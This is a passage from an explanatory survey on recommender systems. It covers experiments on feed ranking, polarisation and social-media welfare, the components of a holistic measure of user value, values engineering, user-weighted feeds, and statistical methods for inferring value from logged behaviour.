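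None of the changes in engagement were statistically significant. Participants with less hostile feeds liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Participants with more hostile feeds liked and reposted at higher rates than the control group. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect is probably small. But the repost rate was more than a third lower with less hostile feeds, which would matter to a platform if real, and the trial was too small to show whether it is.

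A later experiment, both larger and longer, tested five alternative rankings, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*). A browser extension altered participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including 2,729 in a control group. Some of the rankings promoted posts that were constructive or likely to appeal to both parties. One also demoted insults and outrage, another looked for posts that contradicted political stereotypes, and another inserted news from credible sources.

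Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees out of 100. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. The increase on X suggests that its own ranking did not maximize time on the site, so a platform can make at least some changes without reducing the time people spend there.

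People with altered feeds also reported slightly worse recent experiences on social media than the control group (by 0.038 SD on an index of four questions). The statistical evidence for this difference is stronger than for the drop in polarisation. The difference came mainly from the ranking that added news, which lowered the index by 0.068 SD, and the one that challenged stereotypes, which lowered it by 0.064 SD. Stray and colleagues suggest that the inserted posts may have been unpleasant to read, or may have displaced posts that people valued.

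Adding news was one of the two rankings that significantly reduced polarisation, but the people who received it liked the result less. This complicates the case for replacing engagement with a more public-spirited objective, because a change can be good for society without being good for the user. An operator has to measure the two effects separately. They don't always conflict, though. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarisation by about as much as adding news did, with no significant loss in reported experience.

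The effects were very small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that the rankings affected who dropped out.

### The experiments that found no effect

Several large experiments, run with Meta and published in 2023, changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. One replaced the engagement ranking with a chronological feed. Others removed reshared posts or demoted sources that shared the user's politics. According to Stray and colleagues, none of them detectably changed polarisation or other political attitudes. A 2026 study by Gauthier and colleagues switched users of X between the ranked and chronological feeds. It found mixed results for engagement and political opinions, and no change in how people felt about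 the opposing party.

These results are a strong reason not to assume that an annoying feed does lasting damage. They don't necessarily conflict with the Twitter audit, which measured something different. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt about a political group just after reading a tweet, while the Facebook and Instagram experiment with chronological feeds measured general attitudes over up to three months. A tweet can briefly upset someone without changing their politics, and that person may reasonably prefer not to have seen it.

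The type of change probably matters too. A chronological feed removes the engagement ranking but does not specifically remove hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues cut participants' exposure to such posts by 91% and did find an effect. None of these experiments can show what would happen if a platform changed the ranking for everyone, since people had no reason to post differently when only a few users' feeds had changed.

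### Using a platform and wishing it did not exist

All the studies so far compare one feed with another. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked whether people benefit from having the platform at all. Economists usually measure a product's benefit by how much someone would have to be paid to give it up. This measure is problematic for social media because a person who quits while their friends stay may be worse off than if the platform had never existed.

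The researchers therefore asked about both situations, in an online experiment with about 1,000 college students, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. They attached real incentives to the answers. A brief on an early draft, reposted on the forum kbin.cafe, gives these averages:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit while others stay | $59 | $47 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone, themselves included, to quit | $28 | $10 |

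On the usual measure, which assumes everyone else stays, TikTok is worth $59 to its average user. But the same users would pay $28 to be rid of it if everyone else left too. The $87 gap between these values is the cost of being the only person left out. For Instagram, that cost is $57. The early draft estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platforms existed. The blog post *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* gives 60% and 46% from a later draft. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025 reaches the same overall conclusion, that welfare is positive on the usual measure but negative once the effect on non-users is counted.

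This gap comes from social pressure, not impulsive clicking. A student who thought carefully about whether to open TikTok could still decide to do so every day, because staying off it would mean missing out. Better ranking could make the time more pleasant, but it would not remove the pressure to use the app.

The participants were college students, who may feel that pressure more than other people do. They also had to judge a world without TikTok or Instagram, which few of them can have known as adults. The amounts are best taken as rough evidence that many users feel trapped, and are little help in estimating the value of any particular video.

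### Where the gap is large and where it is small

The gap appears mostly as engagement rising without a matching rise in value, rather than as feeds full of things people hated. Twitter's ranking held people's attention for longer than a chronological feed but pleased them only very slightly more, and MovieLens users browsed far more without becoming detectably more satisfied. In both cases, an operator who relied on the growth in engagement would have badly overestimated the improvement.

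The gap is larger for political tweets than for tweets overall. It also seems larger for replies than for likes and reposts, which matched people's stated values fairly well. X's August 2026 formula nevertheless gives a reply ten times the weight of a like. Replies are rarer than likes, which may justify some of the difference, but justifying the full weight as a measure of user value would take evidence that a reply to a political tweet is worth that much to the person who wrote it.

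The apparent size of the gap also depends on the survey question. Surveys about single posts found small differences between feeds, while the question about whole platforms showed that around half of users, or more, would be better off without them. These answers come from different people and platforms, but they need not conflict. A student could want to see every video TikTok offers and still prefer that TikTok did not exist, and questions about individual videos would not reveal that preference.

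## What a holistic measure of user value has to include

When a user's answers about single videos and about the whole app conflict, an operator that wants to move beyond engagement has to decide which kind of answer it is looking for. The aim is a holistic criterion, a standard that judges the recommendations as a whole, over time and on every aspect that matters to the user. What goes into it depends on what "good for the user" means, and there are at least six candidates:

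- Enjoyment in the moment is how pleasant an item is while the user reads, watches or hears it.
- Satisfaction just afterwards is the user's verdict as the item or session ends.
- Reflective judgement is what the user says after time to consider it, perhaps the next day.
- Informed judgement is what the user would say after also learning the relevant facts, such as whether a story was true, and thinking through the arguments.
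- Well-being over months is how the user's life is going. Researchers often measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent".
- Effects on other people include anything the recommendation does to those who did not receive it.

Strictly speaking, user value includes only effects on the person who got the recommendation. But many users care about effects on other people, and those people have interests whether or not the user cares.

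### Four hard cases

A viewer watches six episodes of a thriller in one night, enjoys them all and regrets it in the morning. The recommendation was good if judged by her enjoyment at the time, but bad if judged by her later reflection. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe such conflicts using meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. They define a guilty pleasure as something a person likes but would rather not like. The operator should not automatically favour her morning judgement, because her enjoyment was real and she is now tired. If asked which part she regrets, she may well say the last three episodes. In that case, the operator should stop autoplay after the third episode but has no reason to demote the thriller.

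Suppose a reader learns from her feed that a chemical leak has polluted the local river. She doesn't enjoy the story and feels worse after reading it, but on reflection she is glad to know. A recommender that maximised her mood would hide the story, and one that maximised her well-being over months might too. Not every upsetting story is worth showing her, since a twentieth report on the leak would add distress but no information. The 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues mentions one possible rule, which is to deliver a news item if the user has shown interest in the topic, if it affects her life, or if she could help someone by knowing. They add that nobody has yet turned such ideas into effective algorithms.

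In the third case, a user saves a lecture on Roman law, says she wants more like it, and scrolls past it for a year. Perhaps more tempting items keep getting in the way, or perhaps she likes the idea of being someone who watches lectures. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, admits to a similar gap between the music he says he likes and what he plays. He thinks trusting the record of what he plays is only partly right. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, summarises an article with a stronger claim, that watching people's choices cannot establish what they want or what is best for them. In this case, though, the stated wish may be the misleading evidence. The operator could offer her the lecture when she has a free hour and ask about it afterwards. If she declines, or watches it and is bored, more lectures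 would do nothing for her.

The last case is a joke that demeans an ethnic group its reader doesn't belong to. She enjoys it, is satisfied afterwards and may still approve of it on reflection. Learning how it affects others might change her mind. If it doesn't, only a measure that includes effects on other people will capture the harm.

Reflective judgement is the best starting point of the six, because it gives sensible answers about the binge and the news story and an operator can afford to collect some of it. It is more reliable for things the user has already experienced than for things she only intends to do. Informed judgement would be better still, but it takes much more of the user's time. Well-being can't guide the choice of individual items, since no single video changes it noticeably, and the evidence on whole platforms conflicts. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which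 people who deactivated their accounts for four weeks reported better well-being, and a study of over 2,000 students in which social media use was associated with greater life satisfaction. An operator could still use well-being as an occasional check on a large group of users.

### Good items can make a bad feed

Even perfect judgements of single items would not be enough, because an item's value can depend on what else the user sees. Suppose a reader has three slots to fill and five items to choose from (the numbers here are invented). Three are articles from different newspapers explaining the same new tax law, each worth 5 units to her on its own. The other two are an election guide worth 4 and a comedy sketch worth 3. Once she has read one tax article, a second is worth only 1 unit and a third is worth nothing.

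| Feed | Sum of item scores | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Three tax articles | 15 | 6 |
| Tax article, election guide, comedy sketch | 12 | 12 |

Ranking by item scores picks the three tax articles and gives her half the value she could have had. A discount for repeated topics would help, but X's discount for repeated authors would not, because the articles come from three different newspapers. Discounts also can't account for items that make each other more valuable, such as the first and second lessons of a guitar course.

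The criterion therefore has to apply to the sequence. But an app can make about 10<sup>30</sup> different ordered lists of ten from 1,000 candidates, so nobody can assess more than a tiny fraction of them. According to Stray and colleagues, scoring whole lists is also more complicated for the ranking software than scoring one item at a time.

Some harms appear only across a sequence of recommendations. The same authors point out that a diet video may be harmless, but an endless stream of them could hurt someone with an eating disorder. They describe a method, published by Singh and others in 2021, that finds the users whose viewing histories have the largest shares of unhealthy items and penalises the recommender for the average share among them. The method reduced unhealthy recommendations both for the worst-affected users and on average.

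Benefits can also take a long time to appear. Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024), in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, give the example of a system that recommends courses in which it expects a student to do well, and so may recommend only easy ones. The student could be pleased with every course and still learn less than she would have from harder ones, and the operator would discover this only by following her progress over time.

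### Compared with what?

A recommendation takes a place that something else could have had. If an item worth 3 units displaces one worth 4, the user loses 1 unit, even if she truthfully says the item was worth her time. If she would have found the item anyway, recommending it adds little. A measure of user value should therefore estimate the difference the recommendation made. That estimate depends on the alternative used for comparison, such as last month's version of the ranking, a chronological feed, or an evening without the app.

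There is often no natural baseline. Stray and colleagues think a chronological feed is a plausible baseline for Twitter, which began with one, but makes little sense for Netflix or Spotify. A chronological feed also favours recent posts and lets in spam.

The direction of the comparison can also matter, which helps explain the mixed results Gauthier and colleagues found on X. According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), users who moved from the chronological feed to X's ranking became more engaged, and their political opinions became more conservative. Users who moved the other way showed no comparable change. An operator that tested the ranking only by switching it off would have concluded that it had no effect on opinions.

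### Harm, difference and change

Averages can hide harm. If a feed gives ten people 1 unit of value each, the average is 1, but it is also 1 if nine people gain 2 units and the tenth loses 8. A measure of user value therefore needs a scale that goes below zero and a record of who loses.

A holistic measure of user value also has to include more than avoiding harm. Stray and colleagues note that a rule against false news doesn't tell a recommender which true stories to choose. Jannach and colleagues similarly distinguish a platform that limits hateful posts because its engagement ranking has promoted them from one built from the start to balance political viewpoints.

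People also differ in what is good for them. Some users want to avoid unreliable stories altogether, while others want to see what their relatives are reading so they can discuss it with them. The same signal can also mean different things from different people. If older users read more slowly, for example, time spent on a page will overstate their satisfaction.

The criterion has to state whose interests count. A travel recommender may send crowds to a quiet village whose residents have never used the app, and a music service affects the incomes of artists it doesn't recommend. To combine these effects into one score, the operator would have to decide how many pleased listeners make up for one overlooked musician. The blog post *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations* warns that a single "fairness" number can hide such conflicts. As with the ranking that added news in the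 Prosocial Ranking Challenge, it is safer to measure user value and effects on others separately, then make the trade-off openly.

Finally, the criterion has to stay open to revision, because people's values change, and recommendations may contribute to that. A user may be grateful that her feed taught her to like jazz, but not that it taught her to like quarrels. Ashton and Franklin argue that proving the recommender caused a change can't settle whether the change was welcome, and that the operator has to learn the user's meta-preferences (her preferences about her own preferences). Those may drift too, since a user can get used to a poor feed and stop expecting better. Comparing her current answers with those from a year ago would help reveal this, although neither set is automatically right.

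### Values engineering

Platforms already try to build some values into their recommenders. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) calls the usual method "values engineering". People label examples according to some value, the operator trains a classifier on those labels, and the classifier's output changes what the system recommends.

To reduce clickbait, for example, designers first notice that misleading headlines are drawing people in for a few seconds, and they define the problem. They then collect labelled examples and train a model to recognise others. With that model, they can make reducing clickbait one of the recommender's training goals, favour product changes that reduce it, or demote flagged items directly. Platforms had earlier tried simple measures such as time spent on a page. According to the 2021 paper, recommenders that use classifiers trained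 on human labels do better than those that rely on such measures alone.

The method can promote good content as well as remove bad content. Spotify has defined a playlist as fair if it includes artists at different levels of popularity, a standard that applies to the whole list. In 2017 and 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", as a proxy for well-being. When the paper came out, Facebook had published nothing about whether well-being had improved.

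Stray, Vendrov and their coauthors criticise values engineering for being reactive. Operators fix one problem at a time, often after it has spread. Each fix takes months or years and can cause another problem. For example, optimising for time in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Designers are also most likely to notice problems that affect them and their friends, so their own moral views get extra weight.

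The paper proposes four directions for doing better:

- Better measures. Governments already use sets of well-being questions, which researchers could adapt for recommenders.
- Participation. In one project, the drivers, donors, recipients and staff of a food-donation service each helped to build a model of their own preferences. The models then voted on how to match donations with recipients. Participants considered the new system fairer, and it distributed food more equitably.
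- Interactive learning. Users would steer the recommender as they went along, and it would work out what they meant from continuing exchanges instead of a fixed set of labels.
- Informed, deliberative judgement. The operator could show users a summary of what they had watched in the past month, give them time to think about it, and ask how well it matched their goals.

The monthly review comes closest to a holistic criterion because users give a considered opinion of a whole sequence of items. But if a user says she is unhappy with the month, her answer doesn't show which of several thousand items were to blame.

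The 2022 synthesis gives a fuller list of about 30 values that might matter, grouped under usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety and societal values. Stray and colleagues compiled it from four earlier collections and a workshop with about 40 participants, almost all based in the United States. To offset this, they added ideas from African philosophy and the feminist ethic of care. They don't claim that the list is complete or universal, and many of its values conflict. For example, allowing people to say anything protects free expression but can make others feel unsafe.

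The synthesis also gives an example of how to measure a value. A news service that wants more political diversity could ask raters whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives. It would train a model to predict their answers, use the model to rank articles, and test the result on small groups of users. It could then set a minimum level of diversity so that later product changes don't undo the improvement.

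### Feeds that users weight themselves

Another approach is to let users choose the values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) tested this on X with the same list of 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used. The list comes from the psychologist Schwartz, who arranged the values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), the list draws on a questionnaire answered by 6,059 people in ten countries.

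A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). Then:

score = sum, over the 19 values, of (user's weight × strength of the value in the post)

Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and wealth −1. A post about a nurse's award that rates 4 for caring and 5 for achievement scores 6.5. A post about a new sports car that rates 3 for achievement and 6 for wealth scores −4.5. The model's ratings of 4,562 posts were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical person's were.

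In the first experiment, 141 people compared two unlabelled versions of their own feed and tried to pick the one ranked by a value they held strongly. They were right 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, 250 people set the weights with sliders. They recognised the resulting feed 73% of the time if they had changed one slider and 62% if they had changed more than one.

Hiding the labels was important because users' satisfaction with sliders doesn't show that the sliders work. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reported being more satisfied when they had controls, even though the controls had random effects.

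The order of posts in the feeds people designed had almost no relation to X's own order, with a rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because X's engagement ranking had already selected every post in the pool. Each person also used the system in only one session, and the experiments tested whether people could recognise their feeds, not whether they benefited from them.

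*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers a longer menu of 78 values. In an experiment with 257 people, users could express what they wanted more precisely with the full menu than with values from a single theory. But the researchers had to leave out "diversity of content" because no single post can show it. *Alexandria* and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' formula both score posts one at a time, so neither meets the requirement to judge the whole sequence. A user who turns up the value "caring" could get twenty similar appeals for donations, each with an excellent score.

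Other researchers are trying freer ways for users to express their preferences. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) has users describe in words the feed they want, and suggests that this could make their use of social media more purposeful. It leaves the question of whether this improves well-being to future work. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imagined people with particular values. The study presents ranking by stated preferences as a promising complement to engagement ranking.

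All of these tools require some effort from users. Few people adjust any control, so the operator still chooses the values for everyone else.

### Objections: who decides?

One objection is that this is paternalistic, because adults are entitled to watch rubbish and an operator that shows them something more worthwhile is treating them like children. The best reply is that the reflective judgement is the user's own, so a recommender that follows it is favouring one of her conflicting preferences over another. But the operator still chooses when to ask her, and what she says the next morning is not obviously more authentic than what she would have said at midnight.

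The objection is strongest when the operator overrides something the user has deliberately asked for. Stray and colleagues raise the case of someone who seems to have an eating disorder and wants to see diet videos. They leave open whether the operator may, or must, refuse if research shows that such videos are bad for people in her position. An operator that stops recommending diet videos to her but still lets her search for them restricts her much less than one that hides them. Even the milder policy requires inferring an illness from her behaviour, which invades her privacy and will sometimes be wrong. Offering every user a simple way to see less of a topic avoids that problem, but it won't protect someone who doesn't want to use it.

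Disagreement about values is a second difficulty. Personal weights deal with much of it, since two people can have different feeds. They don't help with effects on other people, where someone's preference has to give way. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers methods but no neutral way to choose among them. Suppose feed A is worth 9, 9 and −6 to three people, and feed B is worth 3 to each. Feed A has the higher total, 12 to 9, and would also win a majority vote. A rule that protects the worst-off person favours B. Stray and colleagues point out that somebody also has to decide what people vote on and whose votes count. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the more basic assumption that preferences adequately represent human values.

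The third objection is that a government might want to use a company's power to turn "tradition" up and "equality" down for hundreds of millions of people. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that engagement ranking is not neutral either. In the X feeds they examined, pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values. Designers therefore already have this power, even if they don't think of themselves as choosing values, but an explicit control would make it easier to use on purpose.

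Letting users set the weights reduces the danger but creates another, since people may filter out everything they disagree with. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can turn a value down, which returns some power to whoever sets the limit. Stray and colleagues discuss outside audits and a public log recording the purpose of each ranking change, the data behind it and what the operator did. Outsiders could then find out that a platform had increased the weight on tradition, but they would still need a regulator, or a rival platform to move to, if they wanted the weight changed back.

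## Inferring value from behaviour

Most users never use a slider, so an operator that wants to rank by user value has to estimate it for nearly everyone. The cheapest source of evidence is the log of user behaviour it already has. People click, reply and scroll for many reasons, but some of these signals are less ambiguous than others, and the operator can use them to interpret the rest. How much it can infer depends on what it is willing to assume about how behaviour relates to value.

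### A hidden variable and an anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, borrow a method from social scientists, who often have to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as socio-economic status. They treat value as a hidden variable *V*, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. Every recorded behaviour is evidence about *V*, and the quantity to maximise is

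P(V = 1 | behaviours)

which is the probability that the user values the item, given everything she did with it. An operator could use this in place of a hand-weighted sum of behaviours.

The log doesn't contain *V*, so the designer has to supply a link to it. That link is the anchor, a strong form of feedback whose relation to value the designer assumes is known. For a negative anchor, such as reporting a post, the designer sets the probability that the user valued the item close to 0. For a positive one it is close to 1. The method then needs three assumptions about the anchor, which are easiest to state for a button:

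- Users press the button at different rates for items they value and items they don't, whatever else they did with the item.
- Pressing the button doesn't affect any other recorded behaviour. This is plausible if people press it last, for example because it removes the post.
- Once a user has pressed the button, the behaviours that directly affect pressing add nothing about value. A press means the same whether or not she opened the post first.

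The designer also draws a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which behaviours depend directly on which others. For instance, users have to open a post before they can reply to it, so an arrow runs from opening to replying.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that users press "See less often" on 4% of the posts they do not value and never on posts they do value. If they press it on 1% of the posts they click, the share of clicked posts that they did not value is 1% divided by 4%, or 25%. If they press it on 0.2% of the posts they retweet, the share is 5%. A retweet is therefore better evidence of value than a click, and the operator can learn this without surveying users.

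The general method also allows for people who press the button on posts they value. Let *x* be the share of clicked posts that users did not value and *y* the share that they did. The example then gives two equations:

0.04x + 0y = 0.01 (pressed the button)

0.96x + 1y = 0.99 (did not press it)

The four numbers on the left form a two-by-two matrix. Multiplying the observed rates on the right by the inverse of this matrix, the equivalent of dividing by it, gives the hidden shares, *x* = 0.25 and *y* = 0.75. The same step works for any combination of behaviours, as long as the first assumption holds. If users pressed the button on 4% of the posts they valued and 4% of the posts they didn't, the matrix would have no inverse, and every split between *x* and *y* would fit the data equally well.

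### Where the 4% comes from

The log records how often people press the button, but not how often they press it on posts they don't value. Milli and colleagues estimate the second figure by comparing two sets of past recommendations. Platforms often choose some recommendations at random, as a baseline for testing changes, while an algorithm picks the rest. The method assumes that the random set contains fewer valued items, and that people treat a valued item the same way in both sets.

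Suppose users click on 10% of random recommendations and 20% of algorithmic ones. Researchers at Twitter assumed that users valued none of the random recommendations and half of the algorithmic ones. Users would then click on 10% of the items they don't value and 30% of the items they do, which averages to 20% for algorithmic recommendations. Out of 100 algorithmic recommendations, the 50 that users don't value get 5 clicks and the other 50 get 15, so users don't value 25% of the posts they click on. If they press the button on 1% of clicked posts, and only on posts they don't value, they must press it on 4% of those 25%. The operator can then apply the 4% rate to retweets.

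The result for clicks comes from comparing the two sets, and the anchor extends it to other behaviours. Both results are sensitive to the designer's assumption about the random set. If users valued 20% of random recommendations instead of none, the same click and press rates would imply that they did not value about 8% of clicked posts and 1.7% of retweeted ones.

Retweets still rank above clicks. Milli and colleagues similarly argue that the assumed overall share of items users value matters little, because it only rescales the results. This defence is reasonable when the operator is choosing between two posts, but weaker when the operator could also show nothing, because that decision depends on the actual probability that the user values the post.

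The researchers call the comparison a rough heuristic and point out a more serious problem. If the algorithm's training rewarded clicks, its recommendations may get more clicks for reasons unrelated to value. The calculation would count those extra clicks as evidence of value, which is the mistake the method is meant to avoid.

### When annoyed retweeters don't press the button

The 5% figure for retweets assumes that people who retweet a post they don't value press the button as often as other dissatisfied users. But someone who retweets a post to mock it may want to see more from the same author, and so may not press it. The table shows how the estimate changes if dissatisfied retweeters press the button less often, with presses still logged on 0.2% of retweeted posts.

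| Press rate among retweeters who do not value the post | Retweeted posts not valued |
|---|---|
| 4% | 5% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 40% |

In the last row, a retweet is worse evidence of value than a click, but an operator using the 4% rate would still rank a retweet far above a click. A designer who suspected this could add an arrow from retweeting to the button. The designer would then have to use the comparison with random recommendations to estimate how often people retweet posts they don't value.

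### The Twitter model

Milli and colleagues applied the method to three days of data on notifications that Twitter's machine-learning system sent to millions of users, such as a notice that several accounts had liked someone's tweet. Users could open a notification from the phone's home screen or click on it in the app's notifications tab, where they could also press "See less often". The researchers used that button as the anchor, assuming that nobody pressed it on a notification they valued. This is a strong assumption, since a user might like an author's tweets but want fewer notifications about them.

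They compared three versions of the network. The first treated all behaviours as independent once value was known. The second added the requirement that a user open a tweet before doing anything else with it. The full model also added arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often". The table gives the probability of value for some behaviours.

| Behaviour | All independent | Without added arrows | Full model |
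|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out of notifications | −99.74 | −0.93 | −0.07 |
| Clicking | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replying | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liking | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeting | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Quoting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Probabilities can't be negative, so the negative numbers are a sign that an assumption is wrong. The researchers replaced them with zero in their main results. In the first version, the figure for clicking means that people who clicked pressed "See less often" about 2.2 times as often as the model could explain even if none of them had valued the tweet. This is probably because people look at a tweet before deciding they don't want more like it. The second version mostly avoids negative numbers, but because it starts by assuming a 50% chance, it still implies that a click is evidence against value, a problem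 the extra arrows fix.

The full model ranks retweeting above replying and replying above clicking, although nobody set those weights by hand. Unlike a weighted sum, it can also weigh a behaviour differently depending on what else the user did. Spending a long time in the app is strong evidence of value if the user opened the notification from the home screen (0.91), but not if she clicked on it in the notifications tab (0.64), because she was already using the app.

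The score for quoting is harder to believe. The method returns a value of 1 when nobody who quoted a tweet also pressed the button, but people who quote tweets to attack them may not press it. Replies score almost as high as retweets, but Epstein and colleagues found that on X in 2024, people's replies, unlike their reposts, barely matched their values. Notifications may attract friendlier replies than a ranked feed does, but the log can't show whether that explains the difference.

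### Judging the measure without engagement metrics

Papers on recommenders usually report how much a new method raises engagement. Milli and colleagues did not, because a measure that is supposed to differ from engagement can't be judged by it. They turned instead to the standard American handbook on educational and psychological testing, which lists five kinds of evidence that a test measures what it claims to measure (its validity). Applied to a recommender, they are:

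- **Content.** The recorded behaviours have to be rich enough to capture value. A platform that logs only clicks would fail here.
- **Cognitive processes.** People must act for the reasons the designer supposes. The researchers decided against using likes as the anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.
- **Internal structure.** The results should fit together as theory predicts, for example with a like counting for more than a click.
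- **Relations with other variables.** The measure should predict what users say in surveys about the content they value, and it shouldn't vary with the author's race or sex.
- **Consequences.** If more users complain or leave after the operator starts optimising the measure, the measure needs revising.

The Twitter study tested only internal structure. Such a test can rule out bad models, as it did with the first two networks, but it is weak evidence for the one that passed. The researchers changed the network until the results looked reasonable to them, and their expectations about which behaviours signal value could be wrong. A comparison with surveys would be a more independent test, but it would cost money.

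### Learning what each user's signals mean

The Twitter model interprets each behaviour the same way for everyone. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) lets the interpretation vary between users. In interaction-grounded learning, a system tries to maximise a reward it never observes, using people's responses as clues. The personalised version gives each recommendation a hidden reward of 1 if the user is satisfied, 0 if indifferent and −1 if dissatisfied. Users may express these states differently from one another, but the method assumes that each user expresses them the same way for all content.

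The algorithm tries to predict from a user's response which item she saw. Suppose it shows a user one of ten items at random. She would linger on the gardening video, which she loves, instantly skip the gossip story, which she hates, and scroll past the other eight, to which she is indifferent. Scrolling past an item therefore raises the probability that it was any particular one of those eight only from 10% to 12.5%, while lingering raises the probability that it was the gardening video from 10% to 100%. The algorithm treats any response that more than doubles an item's probability as a strong reaction. This threshold relies on the assumption that users are indifferent to more than half of the items in a random selection.

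Instant skips also pass the threshold, and at this stage the algorithm cannot distinguish strong liking from strong dislike. An early version had only two states and treated every strong reaction as satisfaction. It raised dislikes by 34% in a test on an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users.

To separate the two, the operator supplies a "definitely negative" signal, such as a dislike button, which satisfied users never press and dissatisfied users sometimes press. Suppose a user presses it on one gossip story in five and skips the other four without pressing it. The algorithm scores each press as −5 (−1 divided by the assumed press rate of one in five) and each skip as +1. Gossip then averages −0.2 and ranks below items that leave her indifferent. But if the operator assumes that she presses the button half the time, each press scores only −2, gossip averages +0.4, and the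 algorithm recommends more of it. The assumed press rate matters for the same reason as the 4% in the anchor example.

In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues simulated dissatisfied users who pressed dislike 20% of the time and skipped the item the other 80%. The algorithm still learned their preferences. Making dislikes rarer slowed the learning but did not prevent it.

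On the image recommender, the three-state version did about as well as the company's hand-tuned formula. Clicks were 7% higher, likes 3% higher and dislikes 7% higher, but all three confidence intervals included no change. Matching that formula without any tuning is useful. In a separate comparison, the three-state version produced 8% fewer dislikes than the baseline, while an algorithm that optimised clicks produced 31% more. These outcomes are engagement signals, so they can't show whether users got more value.

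The assumption that a person responds to all content the same way is also doubtful, since she may reply to one post in thanks and to another in anger. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can depend on content, but say the problem becomes intractable if there are no limits on how it does. Choosing the negative signal is another judgement about value. In a simulation with Facebook news posts from 2016, they chose the angry reaction, which would count against stories such as the one about the chemical leak.

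### Return visits as evidence of value

Another approach ignores how people respond to each item and looks at whether they come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, build on the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, but let users visit more or less often instead of simply staying or quitting. Each visit makes further visits more likely in two ways. Impulsive appeal has an effect that fades quickly, while the effect of real value lasts longer. The visit rate at any moment is a base rate plus, for every past visit, the sum of two terms of the form

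αβe<sup>−βt</sup>

where *t* is the time since that visit, *α* is the number of extra visits that the effect directly triggers on average, and *β* is the speed at which it fades. The table uses the speeds from the paper's simulations, 4 for impulse and 1 for value, with an invented *α* of 0.3 for both and time measured in days.

| Days since the visit | Extra visits per day from impulse | Extra visits per day from value |
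|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

Appealing to a user's impulses and giving her value eventually trigger the same number of visits, but a user who comes back two days later probably does so because the earlier session was worthwhile. The model compares the timing of visits with what each session contained to estimate which kinds of content have which effect.

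Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if the effects fade at different speeds, the sessions contain enough variety, and what the platform shows does not depend on when the user visited before. Recommenders that learn from each visit will often break this last condition.

The tests used only simulated data. When impulse and value faded at the same speed, the estimates of what the user valued were very poor. Even the favourable results needed a lot of data. The experiment that varied the speeds used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions for one simulated user, and a real person making ten visits a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling data from users who seem alike, but this assumes that those users also value the same things.

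A more basic difficulty is that the data can reveal a fast effect and a slow one, but calling the slow one "value" is an assumption, because habit can also last. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, and they accept that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals. The students who would pay for TikTok to disappear were still using it, partly because their friends were. Fewer visits also need not mean worse recommendations. Someone who finds a flat through a listings app stops visiting because the app worked. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models another case, in which heavy use depletes people's interest.

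Agarwal and colleagues reply that studies have found a positive correlation between value and long-term retention. They expect return visits to be a better guide to value than engagement on average, even if their model is only roughly right. This is plausible for a service that people can easily leave, but less so for one that all their friends use.

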